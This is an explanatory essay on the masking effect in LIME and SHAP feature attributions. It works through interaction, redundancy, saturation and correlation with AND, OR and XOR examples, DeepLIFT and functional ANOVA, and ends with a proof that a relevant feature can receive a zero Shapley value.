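# The masking effect in additive feature attributions (LIME, SHAP), and which nonlinear explanations avoid it

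## How LIME and SHAP score features, and what it means for one feature to mask another

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring each input feature for its part in the output. If the input is a loan application, the features might include income and age. The two best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), both represent the prediction as a sum with one term per feature.

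A sum of this kind is easy to read, but it can mislead. In the masking effect, a feature that the prediction depends on gets a score near zero, or a score that hides what the feature does, because of another feature. The two features may act jointly, one may duplicate the other, or they may be correlated in the data. A common proposal is to replace the sum with a richer, "nonlinear" explanation, but this might not solve the problem.

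LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box. They feed it inputs and read its outputs, without using its inner workings. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, gives a medical example in which a model reads a patient's record and predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, where sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with medical knowledge about flu and decide whether to act on the prediction. The explanation is local, meaning it applies only to this patient.

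Now suppose that the model predicts flu only when sneezing and headache occur together, and that either symptom alone leaves its output unchanged. The doctor could receive the same list, with the same two symptoms at the top, and could not tell from it that neither affects the prediction without the other.

### One constant per feature

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods share one form:

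g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

M is the number of features in the explanation. Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is the attribution, or score, of feature i. For the flu patient, (1, 1, 1) stands for the record as it is, and (1, 0, 1) for the same record with the headache removed.

The explanation g is a small model that approximates the black box f. Removing the headache from the record always lowers g's output by the same amount, φ₂, whatever else the record contains, but the drop in f's output may depend on whether the patient is also sneezing. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, write the sum with the feature's value in place of the 0/1 indicator, as w₀ + w₁x₁ + … , and call the result a local linear explanation. This form has the same difficulty,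 since each feature still has a single constant.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so an explanation method that removes features must define what "absent" means. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that simulate removing features and differ in how they do it. A method's removal rule may replace a feature's value with a fixed baseline, a value drawn from the data as a whole, or a value drawn from the data given the remaining features.

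### LIME: a weighted regression around one input

LIME scores features by fitting the sum to the black box near the input x. The user first chooses components that a person can understand, such as the presence or absence of words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. For numerical tables, standard LIME divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles, and its 0/1 variable records whether a point falls in the same bin as x (*Explaining the Explainer*, 2020). Each weight then applies to a condition such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020).

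Next comes the sampling. LIME switches off a random selection of components, turns each altered version z′ back into a full input z, and records the black box's output f(z). It does this thousands of times. Versions close to x count for more, through a weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. The last step is to choose the scores that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

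Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

LIME gives at most K features a nonzero score, to keep the list short. Solving the problem exactly under that limit is impractical, so LIME first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues explained random forests of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop. The version for tabular data that Amparore and colleagues describe adds random noise to x and fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without forcing them to zero.

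*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that LIME gives zero weight, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the model never uses. But the model may still use a feature that gets zero weight. LIME can drop a feature because K is small, or because a straight line fits the model badly around x and the best available line happens to be flat in that feature's direction. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring the fit on the sampled points and reporting it. A poor fit shows that the explanation is missing something, but it doesn't identify which feature has lost its score.

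### SHAP: an average over orders of arrival

SHAP starts from a value function v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values and the removal rule supplies the rest. The value is v(0) when no features are present and the model's prediction when all of them are. SHAP divides the difference between these two values among the features, using a rule Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players in a cooperative game.

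Let the features arrive one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes at the moment feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a plain reading of the fraction: it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the order is random. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

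φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(0)] + ½[v(12) − v(2)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding feature 1 before feature 2, and the second is the effect of adding it after. If the features do not interact, the two effects are equal and averaging them loses no information. If the effects differ, the Shapley value gives only their midpoint.

Lundberg and Lee recommend these scores because of a uniqueness theorem, which shows that among additive explanations, only Shapley values meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the scores to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall. The theorem does not establish whether an additive explanation suits the model.

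Exact computation needs the model's output for all 2^M sets of features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, avoids this by running the same kind of regression as LIME, without the limit on the number of features and with a different weight for each set:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. Nearly empty and nearly full sets get the most weight, whereas LIME's weights only fall as a sample moves away from x. The official software evaluates 2M + 2,048 sets by default, so it relies on sampling when there are more than 11 features, as Amparore and colleagues point out.

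LIME and SHAP also measure importance differently. LIME gives a feature a high score if varying it around x changes the output, while SHAP does so if moving the feature from its background value to its value in x changes the output. A feature can therefore rank high in one explanation and low in the other without an error in either.

### A worked case of a zero score

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give a model with two features in which the masking is complete:

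f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Both features have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is 0.3. The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.7. The removal rule replaces an absent feature with values drawn from the full dataset.

The four values are quick to find. With nothing present, v(0) is the average output over the data, which is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. With only x₁ present, x₂ averages out to zero and v(1) = 1. With only x₂ present, v(2) = −0.7. The prediction is v(12) = 1 − 0.7 − 1.4 = −1.1. So

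φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.6) + ½(−1.1 + 0.7) = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0

Adding x₁ before x₂ raises the output by 0.4, and adding it after x₂ lowers the output by 0.4. SHAP averages these two effects, so x₁ scores zero and x₂ gets the whole difference of −1.7 between the prediction and the average. Someone who reads the scores will conclude that x₁ played no part, but changing x₁ from 1 to 0 would have moved the output from −1.1 to −0.7.

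The zero occurs because the product term reverses the direction of x₁'s effect. The same cancellation would occur at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 if the correlation were 0 instead of 0.3, so the correlation is not the cause.

Hiabu and colleagues derive a general formula that explains such cases. Any model splits into a constant, a main effect for each feature, a joint term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all features at once. Many such splits exist, but under the constraint they impose there is exactly one, and the SHAP value (under the same removal rule) is then

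φₖ = (main effect of k) + ½ (sum of pair terms containing k) + ⅓ (sum of triple terms containing k) + …

SHAP splits each joint term equally among its features and adds each share to that feature's main effect. In the example, x₁ has a main effect of 0.4 and its half of the pair term is −0.4, so its SHAP value is zero. Liu and Hiabu (2026) call this "Shapley cancellation" in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* and conclude that a SHAP value of zero does not show that a feature is irrelevant or inactive at that input.

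A plot of φ₁ across the whole dataset would show many nonzero values, so an experienced SHAP user might object that nobody should judge a feature from one score. Hiabu and colleagues accept this, but reply that the individual score is still misleading. Their reply seems right for the cases in which people most need local explanations, because a patient or a loan applicant receives an explanation of one prediction without the plot.

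### A definition of masking

The phrase "masking effect" has an established use for decision trees, where one variable can keep another out of the tree. For LIME and SHAP there is no standard definition. Researchers discuss the same trouble as interaction, redundancy, saturation or collinearity, and Liu and Hiabu come closest to the word when they write of an "interaction-masking failure mode". A definition that covers these cases needs three conditions. Feature j masks feature i in the explanation of input x when:

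- switching feature i between its value in x and a reference value changes the model's output for at least one setting of the other features, where each of those takes its own value in x or a reference value;
- the explanation gives i a score near zero, or a score that a feature with a quite different role in the model would also get;
- feature j is the reason, either because the effect of i on the output depends on the value of j, or because i and j are statistically dependent and the dependence has shifted credit between them.

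The threshold for "near zero" is a matter of judgement. By default, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) treats an effect as relevant if it exceeds a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over background data.

The second condition covers a strong and a weak form of masking, and much of the disagreement about additive explanations arises because writers mean different forms. In the strong form, as in the worked case, a feature's score vanishes because its contributions cancel at a particular input. The weak form is far more common, because it affects any feature that interacts with another. Such a feature's score is not enough to determine how it acts. A score of 0.5 may belong to a feature that adds 0.5 on its own, or to one of two features that together add 1 and separately add nothing.

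A SHAP value of zero does not always indicate masking. If a feature has the same value in x as in the baseline, removing it changes nothing, so its SHAP value is zero by construction. Sarpong and Commey use the product model f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to show that Shapley values depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the values are ½ and ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the two-feature formula correctly gives 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline.

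"Masking" has two meanings in this literature besides one feature obscuring another. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to mean removing part of an image from the input, which LIME does every time it draws a sample. The term can also mean that someone deliberately hides a model's bias from explanation methods.

### Curvature, interaction and dependence

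Misleading scores come from three sources, and they call for different repairs.

Curvature can hide a feature's effect without involving a second feature. The slope of f(x) = x² is zero at x = 0, so a line fitted closely around that point gives the feature no weight, although larger changes in x move the output a great deal. Sarpong and Commey give an example of saturation, where the output has levelled off. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the slope is about 0.034, while the output is 0.993 higher than at x = 0. Local methods are at risk of missing this effect, but SHAP with a baseline of 0 assigns the feature the full 0.993. SHAP can miss other effects. For f(x) = x² and data with mean zero and variance one, the SHAP value at x = 1 is zero because the output there equals the average output. Curvature alone does not meet the third condition of the definition, since no second feature is involved,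 but a user who looks only at the score cannot tell the difference.

Interaction means that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. There is a simple test. Take two values of each feature, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, and compute

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This is the effect of the first feature when the second equals b, minus its effect when the second equals b′. The difference is zero for every choice of values exactly when the two features do not interact. Redundancy is a special case of interaction. If sneezing or headache alone were enough for a flu prediction, removing either one would not change the prediction while the other remained.

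Dependence between inputs, a property of the data, can distort scores even when the model contains no interaction. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of feature i is its weight times the distance of xᵢ from its average. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) contrasts this with correlated inputs, where fixing one variable changes the distribution of the others and therefore the SHAP values. Hiabu and colleagues add that a feature with no effect on the model's output can get a score this way from a feature it is correlated with. Correlation differs from redundancy, and either can occur without the other. Two features are correlated if their values vary together in the population, and redundant if either one is enough for the model's function to produce the output.

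The word "nonlinear" covers both explanations that capture only curvature in individual features and explanations that also capture interactions between features. The function x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear but additive, because it is the sum of a curve for x₁ and a curve for x₂. A generalized additive model, which has one curve per feature, can represent it completely, and its curve for x₁ is flat at zero and rises on both sides.

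Separate curves for each feature cannot represent x₁x₂. The output rises with x₁ when x₂ is 1, falls when x₂ is −1, and stays flat when x₂ is 0, so no single curve for x₁ fits all three cases. If x₂ is independent of x₁ and averages zero, the averaged curve for x₁ is a flat line, which masks x₁ just as before. Liu and Hiabu likewise criticize partial dependence plots, the standard way of drawing such averaged curves, for showing a feature's main effect but giving no information about its interactions. To represent x₁x₂, an explanation must be non-additive, meaning that it has a part that depends on both features jointly.

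### The case for nonlinear explanations, as an argument

The claim that nonlinear explanations avoid masking is more plausible in some forms than in others. Put as an argument, it runs:

1. One number per feature cannot express a joint effect.
2. Joint effects are common in the models that people want explained.
3. Explanations with joint terms can express joint effects.
4. Therefore explanations with joint terms avoid masking.

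The first premise is the least likely to be wrong. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) describes how additive explanations absorb the interaction into the scores of single features, which may lead users to think the model treats each feature independently. For the weak form of masking, the premise is close to true by definition, since a constant cannot express a condition. This does not imply that every interaction reduces a score to zero.

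The evidence for the second premise is empirical. Oh classified features by whether they act the same way alone and in context in a given prediction, or whether the context amplifies their effect, makes it unnecessary, switches it off or reverses it. On eight real tabular datasets, with six families of models, 45 to 57 per cent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values fell into different classes. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, plus an interaction component that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. These results suggest that joint effects are common. However, Oh selected the pairs for having similar scores, and the classes depend on a chosen threshold. The percentages measure how much a SHAP value leaves out about a feature's role, but they are weak evidence of how often an important feature scores near zero.

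Working examples of the third premise have existed for years. Mahé, the method in *Can I trust you more?* (2018), keeps LIME's sampling but fits a neural network instead of a linear model. It then extracts the interactions the network has learned and scores each one separately. Liu and Hiabu build a predictive model from products of single-feature curves, so joint effects are built into its structure.

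An explanation that can express joint effects may still omit the one that matters. A model with ten features has up to 1,023 main effects and joint terms, so a readable explanation must leave most of them out, and the omitted effects may be attributed to the terms that remain. A score for a pair of features gives only the strength and sign of their interaction, and Oh points out that a negative value can mean either that the two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off.

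Correlation may need a separate solution. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is almost a copy of x₁ in the data. The model has no interaction for a joint term to capture. But if the removal rule fills in absent features with values predicted from the present ones, some of x₁'s credit goes to x₂.

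## Masking by interaction and redundancy: AND, OR and XOR worked through

The flu model that predicts flu only when a patient has both sneezing and a headache follows an AND rule. An OR model predicts flu when the patient has at least one of the symptoms, and an exclusive or (XOR) model predicts it when the patient has exactly one. These are about the smallest models in which one feature can mask another, and their scores can be computed in a few lines. The examples below use a patient with both symptoms, written (1, 1). The AND and OR models output 1 for this patient, and the XOR model outputs 0.

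### The same scores for opposite rules

Let the baseline be (0, 0), a patient with neither symptom. SHAP averages the effect of adding sneezing before headache and the effect of adding it after:

- AND: φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½
- OR: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½
- XOR: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

Headache gets the same score as sneezing in each case, because the two symptoms play the same part in the rule. AND and OR therefore receive identical explanations, even though correcting a mistakenly recorded headache would change the AND model's prediction but not the OR model's. This is the weak form of masking. XOR shows the strong form, because changing either symptom flips its output, yet both score zero, just as they would in a model that always returned 0.

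A linear fit has the same trouble. If all four on/off patterns count equally, the slope for sneezing is the average output with sneezing minus the average output without it, and least squares gives

- AND: −¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂
- OR: ¼ + ½x₁ + ½x₂
- XOR: ½ + 0x₁ + 0x₂

The linear fits to AND and OR differ only in their intercepts, which do not appear in a list of weighted symptoms. Reporting the quality of the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues propose, would show that the linear explanation fails for XOR, where it accounts for none of the variation in the output. It would not help distinguish AND from OR, because the linear fit accounts for two thirds of the variation in both.

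LIME gives more weight to patterns close to the input. When the squared distance counts the removed features, its exponential kernel gives weight 1 to the full record, a to a record with one symptom removed, and a² to a record with both removed. The slopes are then 1/(1 + a) for AND, a/(1 + a) for OR and −(1 − a)/(1 + a) for XOR. A very wide kernel brings a close to 1 and nearly reproduces the equal-weight fit. At a = ½ the slopes are ⅔, ⅓ and −⅓. As the kernel narrows, the slopes approach 1, 0 and −1.

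Those limits are the scores from occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) numerically compares LIME at small and large kernel widths with occlusion and with the Banzhaf value, which weights all patterns equally. Occlusion scores differ across the three rules, but under OR both symptoms score zero even though the prediction depends entirely on them.

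### What a different background changes

The zero for XOR depends on the baseline. Suppose that absent symptoms take their values from a background, a set of reference patients, in which all four combinations are equally common. The average output is then ¼ for AND, ¾ for OR and ½ for XOR, and the scores become

- AND: φ₁ = ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = ⅜
- OR: φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ⅛
- XOR: φ₁ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(0 − ½) = −¼

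The documentation of the official SHAP software reports the same numbers for small decision trees trained on the three rules.

| Rule | SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | Linear fit, equal weights | Occlusion | SHAP, uniform background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ⅜, ⅜ |
| OR | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | ⅛, ⅛ |
| XOR | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −¼, −¼ |

With the uniform background, no score is zero and each rule has its own value, but the scores still don't identify the rule. Symmetry, one of the conditions that define the Shapley value, requires equal scores for features that contribute equally to every combination. The two scores must also add up to the prediction minus the average output, so each is half of that difference, whatever the rule. The OR score is lower than the AND score only because an OR model outputs 1 more often.

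An additive model, which has no interaction, can produce the same SHAP explanation as AND. Like AND, the function −½ + ¾x₁ + ¾x₂ has an average output of ¼ on the uniform background, and at (1, 1) it outputs 1 and gives each feature a SHAP value of ⅜.

Sarpong and Commey call the value function, which fixes what "absent" means, often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley attribution. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows how much can turn on it. In a simulated shipwreck, everyone who is young or female survives and no adult man does. The software explains the survival of a young boy against four backgrounds:

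| Background | Score for being young | Score for not being female |
|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 0.385 | −0.145 |
| Those who died | 1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives the −0.145 even though the boy's youth already guarantees survival because, according to the documentation, it measures a feature's effect even when the other features are unknown. The documentation also recommends a well-defined background, since comparing the boy with those who died changes the question to why he lived. This is sensible advice for anyone with a particular comparison in mind, but all four explanations are correct for the same OR model, and a reader would struggle to recover the rule from any of them.

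### XOR in trained models

XOR is a standard test because neither input is informative by itself. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses it as a counterexample. If the two inputs are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, the pair determines the output completely, but the output is statistically independent of each input alone, so any method that examines the features one by one will find nothing.

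SHAP can do better than such methods. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) drew 10,000 points from an XOR rule and found that every pairwise measure of dependence they tried was zero for both features. They then trained XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, and it classified the data perfectly. Its built-in importance measure assigned all the importance to one feature, whereas SHAP gave each feature a value of 3.19. The arithmetic above suggests why neither SHAP value was zero. With a uniform background, each feature's SHAP value is ¼ or −¼ at all four inputs.

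That balance also depends on the background. If the features are independent and equal 1 in fractions p and q of the background, respectively, the SHAP values at (1, 1) are −q(1 − p) and −p(1 − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, they are −0.05 and −0.45. Flipping either feature still flips the output, but the first feature's score is a ninth the size of the second's, because the first feature equals 1 in most of the background.

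*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable result for SHAP. They compared LIME, three versions of SHAP and two other methods on XOR and single-feature datasets with different amounts of noise and correlation. For noise-free XOR, they took an equal split between the two features as the correct answer, and they report that the SHAP methods always favoured one feature. Two things weaken the finding as evidence against SHAP. The features came from normal distributions with different means, so an equal split is not obviously the right answer. The models were also imperfect. With no noise and no correlation, the random forest reached only 85 per cent accuracy, and its own importance measure split 0.69 to 0.31.

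Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided the second problem by focusing on neural networks that had learned their task perfectly. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added irrelevant inputs. An attribution method failed on a case if it scored a necessary input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. None of the 14 methods they tested, which included Kernel SHAP, captured all the needed information in every scenario. Many did worse on complementary cases, where the answer requires all of a gate's inputs, than on redundant ones. Part of that gap may come from the test, which requires only one relevant input when several are redundant.

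### Ten copies of one feature

Redundancy can lower a strong factor's rank without reducing any score to zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of ten features is on, and adds 0.2 if another feature, z, is on. The ten features might be copies of one test result, entered in ten parts of a medical record. When every feature is 1, the prediction is 1.2, compared with 0 at the all-zeros baseline.

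In any order of arrival, only the first copy raises the output. Each copy has a one in ten chance of being first, so SHAP gives each one 0.1. z always adds 0.2, so it ranks first, even though removing z would lower the output by 0.2 and removing all ten copies would lower it by 1. An equal-weight linear fit widens the gap. A copy makes a difference only when the other nine are off, which happens in one pattern out of 512, so its slope is about 0.002, compared with 0.2 for z. Limited to one feature, LIME would show only z.

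A user who knows that the ten features belong together can add their scores to recover the full 1. This works here because the copies do not interact with z, but it fails in other cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from the philosophy of explanation. A species of beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and carries at least one of two mutations. The baseline for scoring this rule is a case in which all three factors are absent. For a beetle with one mutation, the rule reduces to an AND, so temperature and the mutation get ½ each. For a beetle with both, temperature completes the outcome unless it is added before both mutations, so it gets ⅔. Each mutation completes the outcome in only one of the six possible orders, so it gets ⅙.

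The second mutation makes no difference to the wings, but it cuts the first mutation's score from ½ to ⅙, and the two mutations together now score ⅓. Kumar and colleagues derive the same shift in weights for a dataset that gains a perfect copy of a feature, when absent features take values predicted from the present ones. Listing the copy as a separate feature changes the scores of the other features too.

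They use the beetles to argue that people prefer necessary causes, such as the temperature, to merely sufficient ones, and that dividing the outcome among all three conflicts with this preference. The example only partly supports them, since SHAP does rank temperature first. The stronger objection is that a score of ⅙ does not show that either mutation would have been enough at that temperature.

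### Saturation and DeepLIFT

In continuous models, redundancy can take the form of saturation. Consider f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1). The inputs add up to 2 but the output is capped at 1, so small changes to either input have no effect and both slopes are zero. Even setting one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a user has to lower both to reduce it.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this kind to show that slopes and one-at-a-time perturbations both miss saturated features. Its method, DeepLIFT, replaces slopes with differences from a reference input. It passes scores backwards through a neural network, so it is not a black-box method.

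A network can compute the saturated function as u = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = max(0, u), then the output 1 − h. Between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), u falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0. The slope of h at the input is zero, but the change in h divided by the change in u is (−1)/(−2) = ½. DeepLIFT multiplies the ratios along the path from each feature to the output, here (−1) × ½ × (−1), and gives each feature ½.

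This version of DeepLIFT, the Rescale rule, still fails on min(x₁, x₂). At (3, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), it gives x₂ the full output of 2 and x₁ nothing, although setting x₁ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second version, RevealCancel. It separates the positive and negative influences on each unit and averages the effect of each over the two orders in which they can be added, which amounts to a small Shapley calculation inside the unit. Both features then get 1, as they do in SHAP.

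RevealCancel removes the misleading zeros, but it still gives AND and OR the same attributions at (1, 1). On inputs of 0 and 1, min(x₁, x₂) is AND and min(1, x₁ + x₂) is OR. At (1, 1), RevealCancel assigns ½ to each input for both functions.

The improvement mattered in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences containing short patterns that two proteins, TAL1 and GATA1, bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present. Three methods, including DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, occasionally gave the TAL1 pattern no positive score in sequences that contained both. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this. When a sequence contained several TAL1 patterns, the score for TAL1 was spread across them, which is the dilution described above.

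Saturation is more common in some cases than in others. Integrated gradients, a method designed to cope with saturation, did about as well on images of handwritten digits as multiplying each slope by its input. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that saturation was uncommon on those images.

### Products, and whether Shapley values suit only additive models

AND is a product, x₁x₂, on inputs of 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues extend the example to f(x) = x₁x₂…x_d, with any number of features and any values, where the features are independent and average zero. If one feature is absent, its average of zero makes the expected product zero. The value function is therefore zero for every set except the full one, so each feature gets the same attribution, f(x)/d, whatever its own value.

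At x = (10, 0.1, 2), the product is 2 and each feature gets an attribution of ⅔. Yet raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by 1 per cent.

Kumar and colleagues build on this to make a broader argument about additivity, the condition that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Without additivity, the remaining conditions would permit a cruder rule that gives zero to features with no effect and an equal share to all the others. That rule would be nearly useless for a linear model because it would hide the sizes of the coefficients. Additivity excludes it, and SHAP gives each feature of a linear model its proper weight. For the product, however, SHAP's scores are exactly those of the crude rule. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models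 as the crude rule is for linear ones.

The conclusion is too broad because the product with zero averages is an extreme case, in which the whole output is a single joint effect of all the features. The SHAP documentation also gives a mixed case, an AND rule plus a separate effect of the first feature. With a uniform background, the two features' scores at (1, 1) are 0.875 and 0.375. SHAP gives the first feature the full 0.5 that it contributes by itself and splits only the joint part equally.

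The result for the product also depends on the removal rule. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) considers replacing an absent factor with 1, which leaves a product unchanged, instead of with an average. With that rule, the three scores in the example are 6.75, −8.1 and 2.35, which add up to 1, the difference between 2 and a product of ones. The features no longer tie, and the negative score correctly shows that 0.1 lowers the product. But the rule suits models already known to be products, and someone explaining a black box usually doesn't know that.

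### Equal splits as fair division

Defenders of SHAP can reply that an equal split correctly answers the question the Shapley value addresses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the value through a company that must pay its employees for their contributions to a joint profit. Suppose two employees earn a profit of 1, whether because both were needed (AND) or because either could have earned all of it alone (OR). Equal pay is fair in both cases, and it isn't meant to describe how they earned the profit. The zeros for XOR also make sense on this view, because two people who cancel out each other's work leave no profit to share.

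This reply succeeds against the charge that SHAP has miscalculated. But anyone who makes it concedes the weak form of masking, because they accept that the scores don't describe the mechanism. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls Shapley values a principled framework but makes the same concession, that one cannot tell from individual scores whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, extend the criticism to single scores for pairs of features.

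The reply also assumes that people read the scores as shares of credit. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists by Kaur and others (2020), in which many participants misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A doctor checking the flu prediction wants to know whether it would stay the same without the headache, and a fair division of credit does not show this.

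If SHAP with baseline (0, 0) gives two features ½ each, their occlusion scores are enough to tell AND from OR. Scores of 1 and 1 point to AND, and scores of 0 and 0 point to OR. A score for the pair, or a list of the symptoms that suffice for the prediction, would also separate the two rules. With more features, occlusion scores are no longer enough, because occlusion tests each feature only with all the others present. In the ten-copies model, it gives every copy zero, the same score it gives a feature that the model never uses.

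## What has been proved about the limits of additive attributions

Several proofs about the limits of additive attributions cover much larger classes of functions than AND, OR and XOR. This matters because the masking in those three could be peculiar to very small models. The proofs should be assessed separately, because they rest on different mechanisms and not all of them concern one feature hiding another.

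### Splitting a function into separate and joint effects

The split of a function into a constant, single-feature effects and joint effects, which lay behind the earlier formula for SHAP values, is known as functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, build these parts from the bottom up. The effect of a set S of features is

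f_S = v(S) − (the effects of all smaller sets inside S, including the constant)

where v(S) is the same value function that SHAP uses. A joint effect is therefore whatever remains after subtracting everything that smaller sets account for.

A function from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, makes a good example:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₃)

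The output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. For example, the input (1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1. We assume that absent features are 0 or 1 equally often.

| Features present | Average output | Effect of that set |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | ½ | 0 |
| x₂ | ¾ | ¼ |
| x₃ | ¾ | ¼ |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | ¼ |
| x₁ and x₃ | ½ | −¼ |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 0 |

The effects add up to the output of 1. The switch has no effect by itself. Its interaction with x₂ adds ¼ because x₂ now decides the output, and its interaction with x₃ subtracts ¼ because x₃ no longer affects the output.

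An additive explanation can contain only the constant and three other numbers. One option is to keep the single-feature effects and drop the joint ones. When the features are independent, the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the output, so the loss is the joint effects' share of that variance. For the switch function, this option loses half the variance, and the effect it keeps for x₁ is zero at both values of x₁.

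SHAP drops nothing, but it divides each joint effect equally among its members:

- φ₁ = 0 + ½(¼) + ½(−¼) = 0
- φ₂ = ¼ + ½(¼) = ⅜
- φ₃ = ¼ + ½(−¼) = ⅛

The scores add up to ½, the difference between the prediction and the average output, but they are not enough to recover the seven effects.

The size of a joint effect also depends on how features are removed. For AND at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the joint effect is the whole output of 1. With a uniform background, the constant, each single effect and the joint effect are all ¼. Fumagalli and colleagues define a separate decomposition for each of three removal rules (fixed baseline, marginal sampling and conditional sampling). These decompositions agree only in special cases. For example, marginal and conditional sampling give the same effects when the features are independent.

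### Relevant features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding them at their values in x guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

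At (1, 1, 1), the switch function has two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. All three features are relevant, yet x₁ scores zero. The order-of-arrival formula gives the same result. If x₁ arrives first or last, the average output does not change. If it arrives after x₂ alone, the average rises from ¾ to 1, and if it arrives after x₃ alone, the average falls from ¾ to ½. Each change occurs in one of the six orders, so the contributions are +1/24 and −1/24, which cancel.

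The opposite mismatch occurs at (1, 0, 1), where the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees that output, and {x₁, x₂} is the only minimal sufficient set. So x₃ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is ⅛.

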